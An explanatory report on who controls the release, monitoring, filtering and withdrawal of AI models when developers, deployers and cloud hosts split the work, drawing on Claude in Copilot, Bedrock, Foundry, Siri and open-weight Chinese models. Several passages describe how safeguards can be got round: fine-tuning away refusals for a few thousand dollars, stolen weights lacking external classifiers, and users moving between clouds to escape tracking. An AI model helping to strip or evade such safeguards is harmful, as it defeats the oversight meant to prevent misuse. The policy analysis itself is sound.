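# Who holds deployment authority when one firm builds an AI model and another ships it

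## What is decided when a model is deployed, and by whom?

Deployment authority is the power to decide whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to release an AI model, and to restrict or withdraw it afterwards. A company that trains a model and sells it only in its own app holds nearly all of that power. For many AI products, however, one company trains the model, another builds a product on top of it, and a third may own the computers that run it, so each controls part of the release.

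Such arrangements are common and poorly documented. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They warn that the network is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals. Firms settle much of who decides what in those deals. A claim about deployment authority may therefore rest on a published text, on reporting or testimony, or only on inference, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

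### The firms behind one product

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. Customers can choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude models. GitHub lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Anthropic itself as hosts for the Claude models in Copilot.

When a programmer at a bank uses Copilot, the request may go to Claude running on Amazon's machines. In that case, Anthropic is the developer, the firm that trained the model. GitHub is the deployer, the firm that offers the model to users in its own product. Amazon is the host, the firm whose computers run the model, and the programmer is the user. The bank also has a say, because some models stay off until a business customer enables them.

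The EU AI Act names these roles differently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "developer", "deployer" and "user" much as above, and complain that the Act calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act also distinguishes companies that provide a general-purpose model from those that provide a system built on one. Under the Act, Anthropic would be a model provider, GitHub most likely a system provider, and the bank a deployer.

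A company's role can change from one model to the next, even within a single product. Copilot also offers a model that Microsoft trained and hosts, so one corporate group fills every role except the user's. The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed another option, Kimi K2.7 Code, but GitHub and Microsoft run it on their own servers in the United States and send no customer data to Moonshot.

### How the model gets into the product

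Claude and Kimi differ in who holds the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Anthropic does not publish Claude's, so GitHub uses Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets GitHub's software send requests to the host's computers and receive answers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) includes both arrangements in a scale of six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open.

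A deployer can shape a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The usual tool is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer's software puts before whatever the user types. Users often never see it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes more generally that a service will often modify the user's prompt before passing it to the model. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further on new examples so that it behaves differently. Copilot's Raptor mini, for example, is an OpenAI model that Microsoft fine-tuned.

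A content filter is separate software that inspects the text going into or out of a model and can block it. GitHub filters Claude's inputs and outputs for harmful or offensive content and, where that check applies, for code that matches public code.

### The separate decisions

*Beyond Release* (2025) argues that release settles only whether a component is available and to whom, and that what happens afterwards depends on whether people have the resources to use it and find it usable and useful. When several firms are behind a product, availability alone involves several decisions. The table shows who usually makes each decision for Claude in GitHub Copilot. The full contract between the two companies is not public, so several entries are inferences from how such products work.

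| Decision | Who usually takes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First release of the model | Anthropic | Published |
| Date it reaches the product | GitHub, once Anthropic has released it | Inferred |
| Who gets access | Anthropic, then GitHub, then the customer's administrator | Partly published |
| Permitted uses | Anthropic; GitHub can add limits | Partly published |
| System prompt | GitHub | Inferred |
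| Fine-tuning | Anthropic, or GitHub with its consent | Inferred |
| Content filters | GitHub and Anthropic, each with its own | Published |
| Monitoring for misuse | Anthropic for its most capable models; less clear for the rest | Partly published |
| Updates | Anthropic makes new versions; GitHub picks which to offer | Inferred |
| Suspension and withdrawal | Anthropic or GitHub; a customer for its own staff | Inferred |

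The developer controls a model's first release, because nobody else has the model. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic listed two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable went on general sale, while Mythos went only to approved partners, according to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's rules for models that it thinks need extra safeguards. A deployer that is not an approved partner cannot offer Mythos.

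Once a model is on general sale, the deployer decides when to ship it. According to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026), the company began adding Fable 5.2 to its Copilot office assistant (a separate product from GitHub's Copilot) on 11 November. A two-day gap leaves a deployer little time to test a model from scratch, though Microsoft may have had it earlier.

Anthropic released the Claude models, but Microsoft also decides whether they are on by default in its office assistant. Microsoft turned Claude on for most commercial customers in January 2026, but not in Europe. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) told European customers in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that the setting was off by default and that their administrators could enable it. By 14 November, the plan was to switch Claude on from 9 December for every EU organisation that had not refused,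 according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that British customers face the same deadline, and that an administrator who leaves the setting alone has in effect opted in.

The developer's usage policy lists forbidden uses, and the deployer can forbid more in its own product. Some customers push for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

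Monitoring is less settled. GitHub has an agreement under which Anthropic keeps no customer data from generally available Claude features in GitHub Copilot. Fable 5 is an exception. Anthropic stores the model's prompts and answers and runs software over them to detect harmful use, because, it says, some misuse shows up only across many requests. By default, it stores them for at least 30 days on every cloud that offers the model.

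More parties can suspend a model than can make any other deployment decision. The bank can disable Claude for its staff, GitHub can remove it from the menu, and Anthropic can stop answering GitHub's requests. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, cannot do the same because it has no connection to the copy on Microsoft's servers.

### Three sources of authority

When the companies disagree, the outcome depends on legal right, technical ability and bargaining power. Different companies often hold these, so the one that usually decides may not win. Legal right comes from a contract or a statute. Technical ability means being able to start, change or stop the model in practice. The company that would lose less if the deal ended has more bargaining power.

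Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw in its model and wants a deployer to stop offering it today. The contract gives the developer the right to demand this, but only the cloud company that runs the model can shut it down within the hour. The deployer brings in a third of the developer's revenue and has a rival model ready to use, so the developer could lose a lot of money by insisting. The developer may well settle for a patch next week.

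Within one product, the Claude model a customer selects can determine which firm holds the legal right and which contract applies. Microsoft made Anthropic a "subprocessor" for its office assistant, meaning a company that handles customer data under Microsoft's terms and oversight. Microsoft dropped an earlier option under which customers accepted Anthropic's own terms. For Fable 5, however, Microsoft tells customers that when a model requires data retention, the model's provider, not Microsoft, controls how the data is stored and processed, and that Anthropic's commercial terms apply.

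The company that owns a data centre may not operate the AI model running in it. Microsoft's cloud marketplace, Foundry, offers some Claude models as "Hosted on Azure", but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes this option as a service that Anthropic operates on Microsoft's Azure cloud. InfoQ (2026) reported that even with this option, automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's safety staff to review, so some customer data may leave Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could presumably shut off the machines, but Anthropic has the routine controls. Anthropic's position looked stronger still in the office assistant at the start of 2026, when, according to Berry (2026) in *Data Risks*, requests for Claude went to Anthropic's own computing capacity, mostly in Amazon's and Google's data centres.

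A firm gains bargaining power over those that depend on it. Cen and colleagues write that "Dependencies create power", and point to scarce inputs such as computing power, data and access to models. A deployer that can switch suppliers depends less on each of them. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that in July 2026 Microsoft was already moving some app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own. A small start-up whose only product is a wrapper around one model has no such option.

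The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule shows that customers' bargaining power can partly change a decision the developer had every right to make. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Microsoft offered it to customers but kept it from its own employees while it studied the new retention terms, according to Techzine. Other business customers also objected. Anthropic then partly relented, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes to pushback from enterprises. That headline overstates the change, because 30 days remains the default. Eligible customers are exempt only until Anthropic finishes a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, and it can still block misuse because its usage policy and live safety checks cover all traffic.

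It is harder to tell from outside who controls Apple's voice assistant, Siri. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, while Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and its private cloud (Google, 2026). By June, The Next Web was reporting that the rebuilt Siri used a custom Gemini-based model on Google's servers, with simpler requests staying on Apple's systems. If so, Google is technically able to stop part of Siri, but whether it has the right to depends on a contract that neither company has published. Apple probably has less leverage now than it did before rebuilding Siri around Gemini, since replacing the model would take time.

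### Why the split matters for safety

The knowledge needed to judge a release is divided among firms, as is the authority over it. Reed and colleagues argue that developers understand their models' limits and known failures but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. In the Copilot example, the risk to the bank depends both on how well Claude finds and exploits security holes, which Anthropic is best placed to measure, and on what Copilot can read and change inside a customer's code, which GitHub knows.

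That knowledge does not automatically pass down the chain. Reed and colleagues say this is because firms keep what they know confidential or do not realise that they have created a risk, and because some risks arise only when one firm's technology is combined with another's. Risks of this last kind are the hardest to find by testing, because a developer and a deployer can each test their own part properly and still miss them.

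Firms that ship another firm's model are also tempted to leave testing to someone else. GitHub applies its filters to Kimi, but warns that the model may be "less aligned than other Copilot models", with a higher risk of harmful output, and tells customers to run their own evaluations before enabling it. This advice passes part of the testing to customers, many of whom have never evaluated a model.

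According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI bars children under 13 from its own chatbot but lets toymakers build its models into products for small children, and has said that the toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. The teddy bear maker FoloToy kept advertising an OpenAI model after OpenAI banned the company. OpenAI told the consumer group PIRG that the ban still stood. A parent shopping for the bear can't tell which company is right, or whether either of them tested it.

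One proposed remedy is to divide the work by competence. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) would have each firm handle the risks for which it has enough information or capability to act, or substantially more than the others in the chain. Developers would tell deployers what they need to know, and deployers would ask for anything missing. This is sensible, but it works less well where each firm can reasonably believe that the other is better placed to act, which is when a risk is most likely to go untested. The proposal also does not establish who may ship the model while tests are unfinished or their results are disputed, a question that arose when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

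## What can each firm control under API, cloud and weight access?

Control over a released model depends mostly on whose computers run it and who holds a copy of the weights. A developer can run the model itself and sell API access, let a cloud company such as Amazon sell the model from Amazon's data centres, license the weights privately to one deployer, or publish them for anyone to download.

Suppose a small company sells a coding assistant built on another firm's model, and a user starts writing tools with it to break into other companies' networks. Who notices, who can act and what nobody can undo depend on whether the company gets the model through an API, through a cloud provider or as weights.

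### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. This tendency is in the weights, so every copy of the model starts out with it. Other safeguards are separate from the model. They include content filters, which often rely on classifiers (smaller models that score text for signs of harm), logs of past requests, checks on who is opening an account, and staff who investigate what the classifiers flag. Whoever runs the model operates these safeguards, so a firm that receives only the weights has to build its own.

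Anthropic's two top models show how much can depend on safeguards outside the weights. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. If most of these are separate classifiers rather than extra training, a thief who copied Fable's weights would have something close to Mythos.

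Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals because it changes the same weights that produce them, and nothing preserves the refusals unless the new training data includes examples of refusing. A company can lose some of them by accident while teaching a model its house style, and someone who wants them gone can deliberately train against them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

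A classifier outside the model still works after fine-tuning, as long as the host keeps it running. A host can also test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. Microsoft tests fine-tuned versions of models hosted in its Foundry marketplace for harmful responses, and records only whether each version is fit to deploy. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded copy can skip that test.

The table shows what each firm can usually control under each arrangement. Published documentation supports most of the entries for API and cloud access. The entries for private licences are largely inferences, because firms keep those contracts secret.

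| Question | Developer's own API | Another firm's cloud | Privately licensed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees prompts and outputs? | Developer and deployer | Deployer and usually the host; for some models the developer | Deployer, unless the contract or system design says otherwise | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who sets filters? | Developer; deployer can add its own | Host, developer or both; deployer can add its own | Deployer, within the contract | Whoever runs the copy |
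| Who can fine-tune? | Deployer, if the developer offers it | Deployer, if the host offers it for that model | Deployer, if the contract allows it | Anyone |
| Who can cut off a user? | Deployer; developer can cut off the deployer | Deployer; host can cut off the deployer | Deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can recall or update the model? | Developer | Developer decides; the host may have to carry it out | Deployer; the contract may oblige it to | Each holder, for its own copy only |

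### The developer's own API

On its own API, a developer can inspect or block any request and replace the model overnight. It can still restrict which staff read customers' conversations. At Anthropic, for example, no employee can by default read the traffic that the company stores from its most capable models. If automated checks flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter.

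The deployer controls the system prompt, its users' accounts and any filters it adds. If the developer offers fine-tuning, the deployer can train a custom version, but the developer keeps the weights and can switch that version off too.

In the coding-assistant case, the developer may well notice the harmful requests first, because it runs classifiers on traffic from every company that uses the model. But the requests all arrive through the coding company's account, so the developer may be unable to tell users apart unless the company labels them. The developer can block the harmful requests or suspend the whole company, which would also cut off every innocent user. The coding company can close the account of the user sending them. Neither firm can take back code that the model has already written.

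A developer can also withdraw a model from all customers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for everyone. The company announced this the same day and disputed the government's reasons. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and it has since become available again.

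### A model sold through another firm's cloud

When a cloud company sells the model, the developer may see none of the traffic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents out models from many developers through its Amazon Bedrock product. AWS runs each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

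Anthropic sought an exception for Fable 5 in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted the model on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's entire value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers. One Reddit user with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the privacy agreement their organisation already had with AWS.

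AWS no longer sends Anthropic the content of Fable prompts and outputs. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps this content for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review it. AWS does this because Anthropic requires human review "as a condition of access" to the model. Anthropic therefore still decides that the traffic must be reviewed, although Amazon's employees carry out the review.

The checks differ by model even within Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all Fable traffic. For OpenAI's commercial models, it stores only the traffic that classifiers flag, then examines it automatically. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer for information. It can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or fails to answer.

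Google Cloud applies its strictest monitoring to models it designates "Advanced AI", including every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developer run automated tools over the logs. Google employees may assess flagged prompts and contact or suspend the customer.

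It is unclear whether Anthropic receives the data from Google. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs in Google's cloud. Google's instruction may also be out of date. AWS had the same requirement but dropped it.

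Microsoft's Foundry offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under opposite arrangements. Microsoft runs the service for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts. Microsoft's software looks for patterns of abuse, and Microsoft employees review some of what it flags. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Anthropic operates Claude and processes the data itself, even when Claude runs on Azure machines. A customer who switches from a GPT model to Claude on Foundry therefore changes which company may read flagged prompts. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial firms as saying that a big Dutch bank forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data.

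Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly, but not Anthropic's, and tells customers to run their own evaluations of both. Customers can adjust how strict Microsoft's filters are on the models it sells, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

Withdrawing a model can require action by both the developer and the cloud host. On 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic could not revoke access itself because it could not enter the Bedrock accounts. AWS had little reason to resist because a government order was behind the request. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a host would do if a developer wanted to withdraw a profitable model over the developer's own safety concerns.

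If the coding company buys Fable through Bedrock, Amazon's systems flag the misuse and Amazon writes to the coding company. The company can close the user's account, and Amazon can suspend the company if it does nothing. Anthropic does not see the prompts, and AWS's published rules leave open whether AWS tells Anthropic about the case. The user could then move to another product that gets Claude through Google, and perhaps nobody would connect the two accounts. Customers like Bedrock because it keeps their data away from the model's developer, but that also makes a user who moves between clouds harder to track.

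### Customers exempt from human review

Some customers can use a monitored model without anyone at the host or the developer reading their logs. On Foundry, customers must apply for this arrangement, and Microsoft considers only those who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. If Microsoft approves a customer, it stores none of that customer's prompts for human review. Automated checks may continue, and Microsoft can restrict the customer's access if these checks indicate severe or repeated abuse. Microsoft warns that its detection of abuse "may be less accurate" without human review.

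By default, Google does not log prompts for abuse monitoring on most of its own models if the customer has a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which is a negotiated contract. These customers do not have to apply for the exemption. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google Cloud may log their prompts inside the customer's own environment, but it has no right to have people review them. The name suggests that this version has looser limits on security work, where human review would seem most useful.

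When a cloud provider hosts another firm's model, the developer often decides which customers are exempt from log storage. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer that wants to use OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud with no stored logs applies through Google, but OpenAI approves or refuses the request. OpenAI's prior approval for its own API does not count. AWS likewise decides such requests in coordination with the developer. In both cases, the developer keeps authority over how its model is monitored on another firm's machines.

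On Bedrock, the exemption for eligible Fable customers runs until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement system, in which Anthropic's software will scan the logs that a customer stores and send any warnings to that customer. No Anthropic employee needs to see them. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

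This works well for a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, since the bank wants to know and has trained staff to investigate. It is less reassuring when the customer is a deployer with millions of users it has never met. If the coding company had such an exemption, it would receive the warning about its own paying user and decide how to respond. Most deployers would presumably act, but a careless one could fail to, and without a human reviewer at the host or the developer, an outsider might not find out until after the harm occurred.

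### Weights licensed to one deployer

A private licence gives the deployer the model itself, presumably with strict terms on security and use. Few such deals are public. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines under an investment deal. Apple's arrangement with Google may amount to a private licence, but too little has been published to be sure.

Most of what Apple has said concerns privacy. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model and Nvidia chips, and that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says Apple never stores the data. Apple has good reason to stress this, because to run errands across apps, the assistant needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years (Sullivan, 2026, *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*).

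Federighi and other Apple executives told reporters in June that Siri uses neither the Gemini app nor the infrastructure that serves models to Google's own customers. Requests go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for tasks too large for a phone. The executives said that Apple cannot read those requests and that outside researchers can keep checking this. The German site MacTechNews summarised their comments in *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*.

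If Private Cloud Compute works as the executives describe, Apple has the host's control over daily operation. Even if some of the machines were in Google's data centres, Google could presumably cut their power but not read requests or add a filter. This is an inference, and neither company has published the contract that would confirm it.

The public statements do not establish whether Apple holds its own copy of the weights, whether Google's usage policy applies to Siri, or who decides what Siri refuses. They also leave unclear whether Apple must install Google's updates and what happens to the model when the deal ends. Apple presents the new models as the third generation of its own Apple Foundation Models, which suggests it has wide freedom to adapt what Google supplied.

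Apple's privacy promise also limits anyone's ability to detect misuse. If Apple neither stores nor sees requests, it can block a harmful one as it arrives, but it can't search a month of requests for patterns of misuse. Anthropic considers that kind of search necessary for its strongest models. A phone assistant is probably less useful to a hacker than a coding agent, so Apple's choice may be reasonable for Siri. It would be harder to defend if Apple used the same design for a model as capable as Fable.

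If the coding company held privately licensed weights on its own servers, it would be the only firm able to notice the misuse, and it could close the account within minutes. The developer would learn of the problem only if the contract required a report or the victims traced the attack. It could then end the licence and demand that the company delete the model, but it could not confirm from outside that every copy was gone. In the worst case, the user would break into the coding company's network and steal the weights. No contract would bind the thief, and no firm could recall the copy.

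### Open weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up technical control over every copy. It can release an improved version, but each holder decides whether to install it. A host can still add safeguards. In an account of its safety policies for the UK government, Microsoft (2023) reported that it had turned on its content filter by default for copies of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on Microsoft's cloud. The filter was meant to reduce deliberate misuse and the model's mistakes. GitHub now does much the same for the Chinese model Kimi.

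Such a filter protects only the customers who stay with the host's version. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes three ways to use a model from its catalogue. Microsoft can run the model and screen its traffic, without showing prompts to the developer. The customer can put the weights on rented Azure machines that it manages itself. Where the model allows it, the customer can also download the weights, which avoids the filter but makes the customer responsible for everything.

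American companies now use open-weight models at scale, and many of these models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

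Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Alibaba therefore has no customer account to suspend if Airbnb misuses Qwen, and can rely only on whatever rights the licence gives it.

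The chairs argue that this creates a dependence like the one on Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Their case is political, as the title of the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) shows, but the companies' own figures give it some support. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it said it could switch away from most of the others.

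The comparison with Huawei is weaker on deployment authority, because a Chinese developer cannot remotely turn off Qwen on Airbnb's servers. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but copies that American firms already hold would keep working. Those firms depend on China for the next version. They also inherit the original training, including any flaws or biases. The chairs are right that this is hard to trace, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

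If the coding assistant uses an open-weight model, the company has to notice the misuse through whatever monitoring it chooses to run. If it rents the model from a host, the host may notice too. The company can close the user's account, but the user can then download the same model, train away its refusals and continue without an account. A cloud firm that rents computing power to the user might step in, and the police might find the user, but the developer cannot cut off the user's access to the model.

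An attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a private copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have stopped the attack. The chairs want companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. This would help a customer find a dangerous model in its own systems, but it would not stop an attacker from using a private copy.

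## What can contracts and usage policies forbid?

A contract can forbid almost any use of a model, including legal ones. The effect of a ban depends on who agreed to it, who can detect a breach, and what the developer can do about one. A developer that runs its own API can cut off a customer's access, but one that has published its model's weights can only go to court.

A deployer that buys access to a closed model usually accepts a usage policy and commercial terms. The commercial terms make the usage policy part of the contract and also cover payment, suspension, liability and changes. A deployer that buys through a cloud company also accepts that company's rules.

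These are standard terms, and a signed deal can override them. In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI ranked which documents take precedence in a conflict, with the customer's order form first and the usage policies last. (A later version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.) Under that ranking, if a customer's order form allows something the usage policies forbid, the order form applies. Outsiders rarely see order forms, so they can't tell from a usage policy which customers it fully binds.

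### Forbidden uses and required safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid weapons development, fraud, hacking and the sexual exploitation of children, but they differ on much else. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban real-money gambling and political campaigning. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, has no rule on gambling, and its election rules cover deception and intimidation rather than campaigning itself. Anthropic bans "erotic chats", while OpenAI bans sexual content that involves minors, violence or a lack of consent.

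A company planning a betting app or an erotic companion can therefore look for a developer whose rules allow it. A deployer that offers both firms' models in one menu has to apply both sets of rules or keep track of which model each user has chosen.

Some bans protect the developer's business. Since November, OpenAI has barred customers from using its models to produce training data, scores or rewards for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own, even if someone else trains that model. OpenAI says the ban is for safety, because training on its outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, but the ban doesn't cover dangerous models that don't compete with OpenAI.

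Other clauses allow a use only under certain conditions. Under Anthropic's rules, a "qualified person must meaningfully review" Claude's output before it is used as personal advice or a decision in areas such as law, medicine, credit, housing or employment, and the reviewer must have the authority to change it. The deployer must also tell the affected person that AI played a part. A landlord who uses Claude to rank rental applications has to do both. An insurer can skip the human review when it pays a claim in full. Machinery that could injure someone must enforce limits on its own speed or force, regardless of the model's output. OpenAI's shorter rule prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review".

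The developer can rarely check that a deployer follows the rules in its contract or usage policy. When a landlord uses Claude to rank rental applicants, for example, the developer's logs, if it has any, may show the ranking but not whether the landlord read it before sending out rejections.

### Approving particular products

The change log in OpenAI's usage policies records how the company stopped approving products one at a time. Until October 2022, companies had to submit an app and wait for approval. OpenAI then let apps that followed its policies launch without waiting, and on 9 November it stopped requiring companies to register their apps at all, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later it launched ChatGPT, and it could hardly have reviewed by hand all the products that followed.

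OpenAI again requires approval for a few categories. A company whose service lets others use OpenAI's models directly must "obtain our prior review and approval", but a company that only uses a model to power a feature of its own app does not need to. National security, intelligence and law enforcement customers also need approval. OpenAI can exempt a specific partner from some of its rules for a specific use. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, also allowed for exceptions, for instance where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm.

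Anthropic lets security researchers and life scientists apply for looser filters. Its *Service Specific Terms* allow it to suspend or end such a programme, or one customer's participation, with whatever notice the programme's rules require.

An ordinary deployer signs up, builds its product and ships it without going through any of this, and the developer may first hear of the product when something goes wrong. Standard contracts therefore give the developer little control over whether most products launch, but much more over whether they stay available.

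### One ban, from developer to user

Suppose the company that makes the coding assistant gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and one of its users writes tools for breaking into other companies' networks. Anthropic forbids exploiting security holes "without authorization of the system owner".

The coding company has its own contract with Anthropic, so the ban applies to it directly rather than through Amazon. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and anyone who uses Claude there accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, in a version dated 18 August 2025. For Alibaba's Qwen, AWS is the seller, and the customer accepts the model's open licence.

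The coding company also owes duties to AWS. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) lists forbidden uses for all the models it provides, including other firms' models, and tells customers not to "facilitate or allow others to use" them in those ways. Anthropic requires customers who buy through a cloud company to follow that company's policies, so a deployer that breaks AWS's rules may also breach its contract with Anthropic.

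The ban reaches the user through a flow-down clause, which obliges a customer to impose the same limits on its own customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms". The duty was softer in the March 2024 terms for Google's cloud, in which Anthropic (2024) asked a customer only to "use reasonable efforts" to keep its users within the policy. On a plain reading of the current wording, the coding company is in breach as soon as one of its users is, however careful the company has been.

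Anthropic also says its usage policy applies directly to the end users of products built on Claude. But a user who accepted only the coding company's terms probably hasn't promised Anthropic anything. If those terms don't ban hacking, perhaps nobody has a contract claim against a user who does it, although hacking is still a crime.

| Link | The promise | Who could sue over it | Who would learn of a breach |
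|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and AWS | Mostly secret; AWS reviews flagged Fable traffic | Either firm, presumably | Unclear |
| Anthropic and the coding company | The company and its users will follow Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, usually in arbitration | AWS perhaps; Anthropic only if someone tells it |
| AWS and the coding company | The company will follow AWS's rules and not let others break them | AWS | AWS, if its software flags the traffic |
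| The coding company and its user | Whatever the company's own terms contain | The coding company | The coding company, if it monitors |

The table omits the firms whose networks the user attacks because they have no contract with anyone in the chain. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement expressly ruled out third-party claims under the contract. Liability law determines whether victims can sue on other grounds.

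The last column also depends on which Claude model the company picked. AWS looks for breaches of the developer's policies as well as its own. It can search the Fable prompts it stores, but it keeps no prompts for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever settings the customer chooses. Software might still catch a harmful request to Opus as it passes, but nobody at AWS could search past requests for a pattern. The ban is equally binding for both models, but with Opus the coding company may be the only firm able to notice that a user has broken it.

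Anthropic's service-specific terms allow it to keep and review customers' prompts to its most capable models, even when those models run on another firm's cloud. AWS does not currently pass those prompts on, so Anthropic has no technical means of exercising this right there.

### Asking questions and cutting off access

A developer that suspects a breach can ask about it. Anthropic's customers "must cooperate with reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify who they are and how they use the model. This is much weaker than a right of audit, which would let Anthropic inspect the coding company's records or test its product. If Anthropic asks the coding company how many hackers it banned last month, it has to take the answer largely on trust. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement did contain an audit clause, but it was for the customer's benefit and let a customer ask once a year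 for copies of independent audits of OpenAI's security.

Suspension is a far stronger tool. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or any of its users has broken the rules, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. It can also suspend a customer whose service would become materially more expensive to provide, a reason unrelated to safety. Anthropic can end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice, and the customer can end it at any time.

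OpenAI's standard terms have been more lenient in some ways. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend an offending user, and could do so itself if the customer was slow to act. It could end the contract only if the customer went out of business, became insolvent or failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days. But it could suspend all of the customer's access for any violation of its policies. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* had required "repeated or material violations" for such a suspension.

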